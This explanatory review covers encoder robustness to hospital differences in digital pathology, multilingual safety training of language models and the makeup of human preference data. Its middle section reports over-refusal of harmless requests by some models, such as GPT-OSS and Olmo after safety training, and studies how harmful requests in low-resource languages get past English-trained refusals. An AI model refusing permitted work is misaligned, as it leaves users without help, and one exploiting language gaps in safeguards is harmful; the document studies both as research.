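de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The tiles covered five types of cancer and came from five medical centres. A logistic regression trained on the encoders' coordinates identified the centre for 93–99% of tiles, but the cancer type for only 69–83%. When the researchers instead let each tile's three nearest neighbours vote, one encoder, Virchow2, did better on cancer type than on the centre.

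An encoder could record the hospital without harming the diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes, using breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both. When a breast tile's neighbours lead a classifier to mistake it for colon cancer, about a fifth of the colon tiles responsible should come from the breast tile's own centre if the centre plays no part. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the classifier was in effect matching hospitals.

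To compare encoders, they defined a *robustness index*. For every tile, they took the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated:

index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

Both counts are totals over all tiles. Virchow2 scored 1.20 and was the only encoder above 1. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. An encoder that placed tiles at random would score about 1, because two tiles picked at random from this data set are as likely to share a centre as a cancer type.

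### Two indices with the same name

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues later built a larger benchmark, PathoROB, with 28 types of tissue from 34 medical centres. They published it in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). It also reports a "robustness index", but defines it differently. Suppose a tile's 50 nearest neighbours divide like this:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
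|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 24 | 6 |
| Other cancer type | 16 | 4 |

The 2025 index is (24 + 6) ÷ (24 + 16), or 0.75. The 24 neighbours that match in both respects count on both sides and pull the ratio towards 1, although they can't show whether the encoder matched them by disease or by hospital. PathoROB drops them, along with the four that match in neither respect. As Grisi and colleagues set out, its index is:

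index = same type, other hospital ÷ (same type, other hospital + other type, same hospital)

Here that is 6 ÷ (6 + 16), or 0.27. PathoROB's index runs from 0 to 1. Disease and hospital count equally at 0.5 on this index and at 1 on the 2025 index, so a score of 0.86 is good on PathoROB's scale but poor on the 2025 one. PathoROB also ignores neighbours from the tile's own slide. All the scores below use PathoROB's index.

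Kömen and colleagues tested 20 encoders, which scored between 0.463 and 0.877. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that Kömen's team found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness.

### More slides or better-chosen ones

In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) compare six earlier encoders with their own, which they trained at the company Caris Life Sciences. The scores are averages over three PathoROB data sets. Some details about the slides' origins come from two surveys, *A new era in computational pathology* and *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*.

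| Encoder | Slides | Where they came from | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | Public collections | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | Two Boston hospitals and a public tissue collection | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 28 US cancer centres | 0.630 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | Boston health system that includes both UNI hospitals | 0.757 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1,000,000 | Private collection | 0.814 |
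| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | A New York cancer centre and institutions worldwide | 0.861 |
| HERO | 575,000 | One laboratory, three scanner platforms | 0.892 |

Among the six earlier encoders, the index rises with every increase in the number of slides. A straight line fitted to them rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in slides. But it predicts only about 0.74 for a collection of HERO's size, so something other than the number of slides must account for HERO's score.

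Larger collections may also include more hospitals, which could explain part of the trend. The few known details give little support for this. Prov-GigaPath's slides came from many more hospitals than UNI's, yet it scored only 0.03 higher, slightly less than the trend predicts from the number of slides alone. The comparison between UNI and UNI2 comes closest to showing the effect of more data from the same source. UNI2's index was 0.16 higher, but it also has more than twice as many parameters.

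The first Virchow used 1.5 million slides from the New York centre alone, and Virchow2 added slides from other institutions. On Camelyon, the index rose from 0.751 for Virchow to 0.806 for Virchow2. But Virchow2 also used twice as many slides and a different training method, so the gain can't be credited to the added institutions.

### How HERO chose its tiles

Li and colleagues give three possible reasons for HERO's high score: a diverse archive, the selection of tiles, and the training method.

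A random sample of tiles would mostly show a few common, large tissues. Samples from the female genital tract made up 7% of HERO's slides but 27% of its tiles, because the sections are large. The researchers therefore used an existing encoder to sort 1.1 billion tiles into 10,000 groups by appearance. They took tiles from each group up to the same limit, keeping every tile in groups below it, for a total of 500 million.

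Suppose the developers want to sample 100 tiles from three groups of 900, 80 and 20. A random sample would contain about 90, 8 and 2 tiles from these groups, while a limit of 40 per group would change that to 40, 40 and 20. The limit gives rare tissues more weight in training, and may do the same for unusual stains if they end up in their own groups.

Li and colleagues tested only one part of this recipe, a final round of training that preserves how similar the small patches within a tile are to one another. It raised the index from 0.881 to 0.892, but HERO would have come first without it. They did not train a version on randomly sampled tiles or on a different archive, and they caution that their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the archive, the selection, the design and the training.

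"One laboratory" may also understate the variety. Caris tests tumours for doctors at other institutions, so its archive probably contains tissue from many hospitals.

### Large collections that didn't help

The trend is much weaker in a wider set of encoders. Grisi and colleagues list the number of training slides and the Camelyon score for 20 encoders, and the rank correlation between the two is about 0.37.

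| Encoder | Slides | Index on Camelyon |
|---|---|---|
| Hibou-L | More than 1,000,000 | 0.013 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.108 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 100,000 | 0.774 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 0.842 |
| DINOv2-B | None (ordinary photographs) | 0.561 |

CONCHv1.5 started as UNI and was then trained on 1.26 million captioned images, mostly from scientific articles and teaching material. Captions usually describe the disease and not the stain, so training on them pushes the encoder toward ignoring the stain. The images probably also came from many laboratories, so either the captions or the variety of laboratories could explain the improvement.

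Hibou-L and GenBio-PathFM both used slides from the same supplier, HistAI. GenBio-PathFM combined them with three other collections and scored far higher with less than a fifth as many slides, but it also used a different training method. Two encoders trained only on TCGA show how much can change without a new source. In Filiot and colleagues' tests, Phikon averaged 0.476 over the three data sets and Midnight-12k averaged 0.759, about the same as UNI2. Midnight-12k had 12,000 slides, twice as many as Phikon, but also a much larger network and a different training method. (TCGA is one of the three test sets, which may flatter both.)

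DINOv2-B, which had never been trained on tissue, scored higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, but it was slightly worse than all of them at telling tumour from healthy tissue. Pretraining on slides seems to have made many encoders capture more information about both cancer and hospitals, often with a larger increase for hospitals.

### Raising the index after pretraining

In 2026, several teams made existing encoders more robust by briefly training them further. Filiot and colleagues did this for ten encoders and raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that Filiot's team had not published its training recipe by September, and offers an open method, SPECTRA.

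SPECTRA uses a data set called PLISM, which covers 46 types of tissue, with neighbouring slices stained in 13 ways and each slide scanned on seven scanners. This gives 91 versions of nearly the same tissue, with 16,278 matching locations in each. SPECTRA trains on 50 of the versions.

At each step, the method picks two versions and 900 locations. For each tile in one version, the encoder has to find the matching tile among the 900 in the other. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the right one. Leaving out a weighting that hardly affected the index, the penalty for each tile is:

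loss = −ln( e^(s/0.07) ÷ Σ e^(sⱼ/0.07) )

Here *s* is the similarity to the matching tile, and the sum runs over the similarities *sⱼ* to all 900 candidates. If the matching tile has a similarity of 0.8 and each of the others has 0.5, the match gets a probability of 7% and the loss is 2.6. If training lowers the others to 0.2, the probability rises to 85% and the loss falls to 0.16.

| Encoder | Index before | After Filiot's method | After SPECTRA |
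|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

After either method, Midnight-12k scores as high as Virchow2, which was trained on about 250 times as many slides. SPECTRA changed less than 5% of each encoder's parameters and took only 100 to 200 steps. PLISM comes from a single institution, so the encoders became more robust by this measure without data from more hospitals. The improvement came from examples in which the stain and scanner changed while the tissue stayed almost the same, and one laboratory could make those deliberately.

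Phikon's score on Camelyon rose only from 0.011 to 0.244 with Filiot's method. SPECTRA's scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training. Neighbouring slices also differ slightly in their biology, so the method could teach an encoder to ignore real differences.

Other work points in the same direction. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strongly altered images. Models using it showed fewer signs of information specific to one data set. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that encoders were less affected by new stains and scanners when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

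### Whether a better index means a better diagnosis

Grisi and colleagues tested whether the index predicts how much a shortcut harms a classifier. They trained simple classifiers on tiles in which the hospital and the diagnosis were at first unrelated, then strengthened the link in stages until the hospital fully predicted the diagnosis, keeping the number of tiles constant. Encoders with a higher index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on new tiles from groups of hospitals represented in the training data.

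They also proposed a replacement for the index, which has a serious gap. It can only use tiles with at least one informative neighbour, and on Camelyon that was between 10% and 46% of tiles, depending on the encoder. Their measure instead finds, for every tile, the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from another hospital and the five nearest with another diagnosis from the same hospital. It then compares the average distances:

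margin = (distance to same hospital − distance to same diagnosis) ÷ (sum of the two distances)

A negative margin means the hospital matters more than the disease. On Camelyon, 13% of tiles had a margin of zero or below with Virchow2, compared with 99% with Hibou-L. An encoder's median margin predicted the harm from shortcuts about as well as the index did, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. The correlations fell to 0.64 to 0.85 at hospitals absent from the training data.

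Resisting a shortcut is only part of making a good diagnosis. In Li and colleagues' comparison on 39 whole-slide tasks, such as predicting mutations or survival, HERO came first with an average score of 0.673. But Virchow2, which had the second-highest index in their table, scored 0.643, below UNI at 0.655. These tasks don't specifically test new hospitals, so an encoder could score higher by recognising a familiar hospital.

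Ebbert and Della Corte found a similar mismatch when they trained classifiers on eight slides to grade prostate cancer and tested them on a ninth. Classifiers using Virchow2 graded 47% of tiles correctly, no better than those using Phikon-v2. The best encoder, at 60%, had been trained only on prostate tissue, and its coordinates revealed which slide a tile came from more clearly than any other encoder's. Nine slides from one hospital are weak evidence about robustness elsewhere, but the result shows that an encoder can record irrelevant details and still be the most useful.

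Fine-tuning for robustness usually improved other results a little. SPECTRA raised the average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks by 0.009 to 0.038. But calibration worsened for four of its seven encoders, and scores on one set of TCGA tiles fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. The encoders may have stopped relying on cues to the hospital that had inflated their scores, or they may have lost useful information about the disease. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* doesn't establish which, and states that none of its evidence measures diagnostic accuracy. Filiot and colleagues also acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well performance on a particular task holds up elsewhere.

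One of Grisi and colleagues' results comes from a real diagnostic task in a new population. They used Prov-GigaPath's whole-slide encoder to train a classifier to detect cancer in prostate biopsies from a Dutch and a Swedish hospital, then tested it on 324 biopsies from a Middle Eastern population. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on cancerous and benign biopsies, was 55%, where guessing gives 50%. It failed even though the hospital and the diagnosis were unrelated in the training set, so it could not have learned to predict the diagnosis by recognizing the hospital.

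## Safety training in English, tested in other languages

*Safety training* teaches a language model, after pretraining, to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. It resembles the final step for the health-record and slide models, but the populations here are languages. Pretraining text comes from many languages, but most safety examples are in English. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in English may not refuse them in Latvian or Swahili.

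A typical training example contains a request, an answer the developer prefers and one the developer rejects. If the request is for help with a false insurance claim, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one contains instructions. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its original version.

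The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A model could score 0% by refusing everything, so some researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. These two measures correspond to missed cases and false alarms in the medical studies. *Language consistency* is the share of answers in the same language as the question.

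In 2023 and 2024, several teams found that models refused less reliably in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) summarises these results and adds that one team found limited transfer even to Chinese. More recent experiments vary the languages of the safety examples.

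### English examples alone, or twelve languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani used Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta had already given both models safety training, so the researchers started from altered versions that had mostly lost the ability to refuse. They used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with 2,889 examples in each training language. They then tested the models on 1,400 new requests in each of 12 European languages.

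The table shows attack success rates. The "larger" languages are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
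| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| The six larger | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. But the 70B model's attack success rate was still 20% in Slovenian and 14% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. Training on all twelve languages reduced the model's average rate across them from 5.1% to 0.5%.

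The 8B model did better with English alone (2.5% on average) than with all twelve languages (3.5%), although Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the twelve-language set as the best for both models. Language consistency, or how often a model replies in the user's language, may explain this. After English-only training, the 8B model's consistency fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, presumably because it often replied in English. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. The results therefore don't show that larger models transfer safety training less well, because the 70B model was refusing in languages that the 8B model partly avoided using.

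The twelve-language set also had twelve times as many examples as the English one, so the 70B model's improvement could come from quantity, variety or both. Results in the smaller languages hint that the choice of languages mattered. Adding five larger languages to English reduced the success rate of attacks on the 70B model in the smaller languages from 9.1% to 5.2%, even though the training set had no examples in those languages. Adding examples in the smaller languages reduced it to 0.8%. As with the stroke scans, data from the target brought an improvement that data from other sources had not.

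All the preferred answers in this training set were refusals. The researchers checked the models' fluency and their general knowledge, which barely changed, but not whether they refused harmless requests. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the models becoming too ready to refuse.

### Twelve models, each trained on one language

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. The training sets were about the same size, which makes the comparison between training languages fair. The table gives each model's average attack success rate on the other eleven languages.

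| Training language | Attack success in the other eleven |
|---|---|
| English | 2.7% |
| French | 3.7% |
| German | 6.2% |
| Polish | 8.6% |
| Czech, Spanish | 8.9% |
| Italian | 11.4% |
| Slovenian | 11.6% |
| Slovak | 11.7% |
| Portuguese | 12.1% |
| Lithuanian | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 22.0% |

English was the best source language and Latvian the worst. One reason may be that Llama's pretraining data contained far more English than Latvian. Another may be that the altered models kept traces of Meta's original safety training, which English examples could most easily restore.

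The researchers also report better transfer between related languages. The model trained on Portuguese gave harmful answers to only 2% of Spanish requests, and the one trained on Spanish gave them to only 2% of Portuguese requests. The Slovak model did better in Czech than in Slovak.

But relatedness does not reliably predict how well examples in one language protect another. English and French examples protected Spanish even better than Portuguese ones did, while the model trained on Italian examples still gave harmful answers to 12% of Spanish requests. Latvian is the closest living relative of Lithuanian, yet Latvian examples left 18% of Lithuanian requests with harmful answers, more than examples in nine of the ten other languages did. How well the model knows the language of the examples seems to matter at least as much as relatedness.

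### Fifty thousand examples from one, five or 23 languages

None of these comparisons holds the number of examples fixed while adding languages. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, but they measured the general quality of answers, not refusals. They trained Aya 23, a multilingual model from their own company, Cohere, and had GPT-4 compare its answers from before and after this training. The table shows the percentage of answers that improved minus the percentage that got worse, averaged over 23 languages.

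| Examples | Languages | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | English | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 4.7 | 18.6 |
| 50,000 | 23 | 9.9 | 16.0 |
| 230,000 | 23 | 11.2 | 16.4 |

DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers. In RLOO, the model writes new answers during training and a second model scores them.

With RLOO, replacing four fifths of the English examples with examples in Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese more than doubled the gain. Using 4.6 times as many examples from the same 23 languages added almost nothing. Languages absent from the training data also improved more, by 19.4 points after training on five languages compared with 7.3 after training on English alone. (The English-only average includes the four added languages, which the five-language model had trained on.) English improved by 25 points with five languages, compared with 9 with English alone.

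This is the clearest evidence in this field for variety over quantity, but the way Dang and colleagues built their data may exaggerate the benefit of variety. For every language except English, one of the two answers in each pair was a machine translation, and it was the rejected answer 91% of the time. The model therefore learned from the non-English examples to avoid awkward translated phrasing, which it could not learn from the English ones. Variety also helped DPO much less. In languages absent from training, DPO's gain rose only from 2.0 to 3.8 points, and spreading the 50,000 examples over 23 languages reduced its gain in English from 18.5 points to 8.

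### Why training against toxic English also worked in Korean

Some safety training in English alone does transfer well to other languages. Li, Yong and Bach used DPO to train models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models the openings of texts in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it fell from 64% to 20%. The researchers think the larger models improved less because training changed less than 2% of their parameters.

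To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at mGPT's neurons. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern by making certain words more likely. Among the 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that promoted toxic content. Some of these raised the probability of words with similar meanings in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. The English training made these neurons less active in all 17 languages.

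The researchers also turned down all 36 neurons without any training, which lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is causal evidence that the languages share some of the neurons that produce toxic text, so English training that suppresses those neurons should reduce toxicity in the other languages too.

Safety training should then transfer best to languages that the model represents similarly to English. To test this, Li and colleagues measured how often they could match a sentence to its English translation by comparing mGPT's internal representations of the two. The more accurate the matching, the more toxicity fell, with a correlation of 0.73. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other languages close to English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four with the least pretraining text of the 17 languages.

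In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, a shared representation makes the divergence between two languages small, even though their words look nothing alike. The error of the best joint model, λ, should also be small if a good answer in one language is a good answer in the other, though people from different cultures may disagree about what a good answer is.

Refusal is probably harder to transfer than avoiding toxic text. A model can become less toxic by using certain words less, but to refuse, it has to recognise what a request is for and write a different kind of answer. Li and colleagues also didn't test any low-resource languages, because the software that scored toxicity didn't cover them.

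### A weak link in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, a network represents a request as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, *r*, is the English *refusal direction*. They calculated the same difference, *t*, for each African language, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

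retained share = (*t* · *r*) ÷ (*r* · *r*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. For example, if the lists had only two numbers each, with *r* = (10, 0) and *t* = (1, 5), the retained share would be 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. In this example, the model still separates harmful from harmless requests in the second language, but mostly along a different direction.

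| | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2% | −7% | −1% |
| Hausa | −1% | −2% | 1% |
| Swahili | −7% | 27% | −1% |
| Twi | 4% | 6% | 9% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and the exception is Swahili in Llama. Rewriting the requests to suit local culture changed the results little and in no consistent direction. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so its failure to refuse was not due to poor language ability.

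Oppong and colleagues call this evidence correlational. A language could have its own refusal direction that protects its speakers but doesn't resemble the English one. The models also break Amharic words into many small fragments, which may by itself distort the measurement. A causal test would be to add the English direction while the model processes a Twi request and check whether it then refuses, much as Li and colleagues changed mGPT's neurons.

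The measure's link to behaviour is also uncertain. Native speakers judged Llama's refusals to be comparatively better in Swahili, as the 27% would suggest. Yet in the self-distillation experiments described next, an untreated Llama model failed on 70% of harmful Swahili requests, its worst result in any language. (The two teams may have used different versions of Llama, and their requests differed.)

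### Teaching a model with its own English judgement

If a model already refuses in English, it may only need to connect a request in another language with what it does in English. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, do this with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student:

1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
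2. The teacher receives the Bengali request, its English translation, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
3. One of the two writes an answer. In one version of the method it is the student, and in the other the teacher.
4. At every token (a word or part of a word) in that answer, both copies give a probability to each possible next token.
5. Training changes the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.

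The method measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *s* ln(*s*/*t*), where *s* is the student's probability for a token and *t* is the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to a token that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins to comply, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or 1.36. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04.

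Most tokens in an answer hardly affect whether it is safe, so the method also gives each one a weight. The weight is high when the teacher gives one token a high probability and the student gives that token a low one. In the example, the weight is about 0.72 before training and 0.18 after. These figures don't include the final step, which rescales the weights over the whole answer.

Qin and colleagues used training requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested four models in those languages and six others. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B in the six new languages, when the student wrote the answers.

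| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5% | 1.3% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 1.3% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Swahili | 69.5% | 4.1% |
| Javanese | 39.4% | 5.1% |

Ordinary DPO also improved results in most of these languages, but it left Swahili at 53%. Self-distillation hardly changed the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test, while DPO lowered it from 48% to 42%. Neither that test nor the study's mathematics test would show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

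Removing the English translation from the method raised the average attack success rate over all ten languages from 2.0% to 8.0%. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the translation and the instruction raised the rate to 11.6% and reduced the knowledge score to 19%.

Self-distillation changes the language of a request but keeps its meaning the same, as SPECTRA did with the stain on tissue slides, so the model learns to ignore the language. But the method can only transfer safeguards the model already has in English, and it needs good translations.

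This training also can't teach a model to write a language it barely knows. Qwen 3 still had an attack success rate of 64% in Swahili after the teacher-written version of the training. Invalid answers, which Qin and colleagues count as failures, made up 57 of those 64 percentage points, and unsafe answers made up the other 7.

### Forty-four languages in training, sixty in testing

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, instead produced safety data in many languages at once. Their software replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks and translates the rest. It then fills the blanks in the new language with harmful terms, harmless terms or local names. The software made about 1.8 million requests in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones, and the researchers used part of these for training. They expanded 200 other requests into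 60 languages for testing.

A model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse anything phrased like a harmful request. The harmless versions guard against this by pairing the same phrasing with harmless content, so that phrasing alone no longer predicts the right answer.

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 new languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
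| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Attack success fell almost as far in the 16 new languages as in the trained ones (the table leaves out English). Some of the new languages have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque and Georgian have no close relatives there, and attack success against Apertus still fell below 2% in both. Two African languages, Hausa (6.9%) and Zulu (9.7%), account for almost all of Apertus's remaining gap between new and trained languages. Without them, its average in the new languages would be 1.4%.

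Safety training in a language didn't always make a model safer in it, either. The success rate of attacks on Olmo in Amharic rose from 6% to 23%, although Amharic was in the training set. Perhaps before safety training the model wrote too little coherent Amharic to be harmful.

Neuwinger and colleagues didn't compare these models with ones trained on the same number of examples in English alone, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 44 languages were necessary. Qin and colleagues trained on four languages and got similar rates in new ones, though they used different models and test requests.

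The training also had drawbacks. Olmo's over-refusal rose from 3% to 20%, while Llama's hardly changed and Apertus's fell. Llama's score on a school mathematics test dropped from 84% to 69%. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

### What current models do

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested recent open models as their developers released them.

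| Model | Attack success, original English requests | Attack success, translated requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The early finding that models are safest in English no longer holds for all models. Gemma and Llama gave harmful answers more often to the English requests than to the translated ones. The translated requests also differ from the English ones in some details, so small differences in the results mean little. Olmo still fits the early finding, giving harmful answers to none of the English requests and about one in seven of the translated ones.

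Attack success alone is a poor measure of safety, as OpenAI's GPT-OSS shows. The model almost never gave a harmful answer in any language, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that it almost always replied to harmful requests with the same English sentence, whichever of the 12 tested languages the request was in.

Developers' own results by language are harder to find. The closest are those for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, which supported Neuwinger's study. Between two versions of the 8B Apertus model, the attack success rate on translated requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, but over-refusal rose from 10% to 25%.

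Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Overall rates like these can hide poor performance in one language, just as the city hospital's overall accuracy could hide errors on its few rural patients.

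## Preferences collected from one group of people

A person or another model chose the preferred answer for each safety example in the previous section. A human rater sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one. If most raters come from one country or social group, more ratings from them may teach the model that group's preferences more precisely without making it any better for other groups.

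### From choices to scores

A *reward model* is a network that gives each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Raters only choose between answers, so turning their choices into scores takes an assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*:

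P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. The penalty in training works as it did for the health-record models: the lower the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, the higher the penalty. When 70% of raters prefer the first of two answers, the average penalty is lowest with a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. (DPO uses the same formula but trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model.)

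The formula does not depend on who the rater is. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that this amounts to inventing a single user whose preferences are the average of everyone's.

That average has often come from few people. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned mostly from English speakers in the US and Southeast Asia, and most later datasets of human preferences don't report who the raters were, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models built with fewer than 20 trained annotators. Software then extended their work to tens of millions of preference pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set gave almost no improvement.

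Two datasets contain preferences from raters who were deliberately recruited to be more varied. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The table compares them with HH, an earlier dataset from Anthropic.

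| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

### When the right answer depends on who is asked

Raters can disagree about which answer is better without either being mistaken. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. In contrast, whether a patient has pneumonia is a fact about the patient, although two hospitals may label a disease differently, as they do with sepsis.

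Suppose 70% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the first of two answers, and a developer collects ratings only from group A. If the raters are independent, the estimate for A has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*), where *p* is the true share and *m* is the number of ratings (*Judging with Confidence*, 2025).

| Ratings from group A | Standard error for A | Error if applied to B |
|---|---|---|
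| 100 | 4.6 points | about 30 points |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | about 30 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.046 points | about 30 points |

Ratings from group B would correct the estimate for B, but the two groups would still disagree. Giving everyone the first answer goes against the preferences of 30% of A and 60% of B, a total of 0.90, while giving everyone the second goes against 70% of A and 40% of B, a total of 1.10. The lower total is λ, the error of the best joint model in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. A model given each user's group could reduce the total to 0.70, so only 0.20 of the error comes from the difference between the groups, and the rest comes from disagreement within them.

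### More ratings or more raters

Barreto and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove a bound on how far a reward model's average penalty in training can be from its average over all users. Suppose *m* raters each rate *n* pairs. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the bound is proportional to:

√((*W*/*n* + *B*) ÷ *m*)

*W* is how much the penalty varies among one rater's choices, and *B* is how much the average penalty varies from rater to rater. More ratings per person reduce only the part that comes from *W*. With *W* = 0.16 and *B* = 0.04, for example, the formula gives:

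| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.014 |

Collecting a hundred times more ratings from the same 100 people lowers the bound by about 15%, and no number of ratings from those people can bring it below 0.020. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 1,000 people lowers it by 40%. For any fixed number of ratings, the bound is lowest when every rating comes from a different person. But the bound assumes that the raters are a random sample of the model's users, so recruiting 1,000 people from group A would do little to make the model more reliable for group B.

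The researchers tested this with artificial raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They kept the same 60,829 training examples and varied the number of raters. A reward model that could adapt to new users predicted their choices better when it had learned from more raters. However, the artificial raters' preferences were weighted sums of features, which is the form the model assumes, and real preferences may not fit that form as well.

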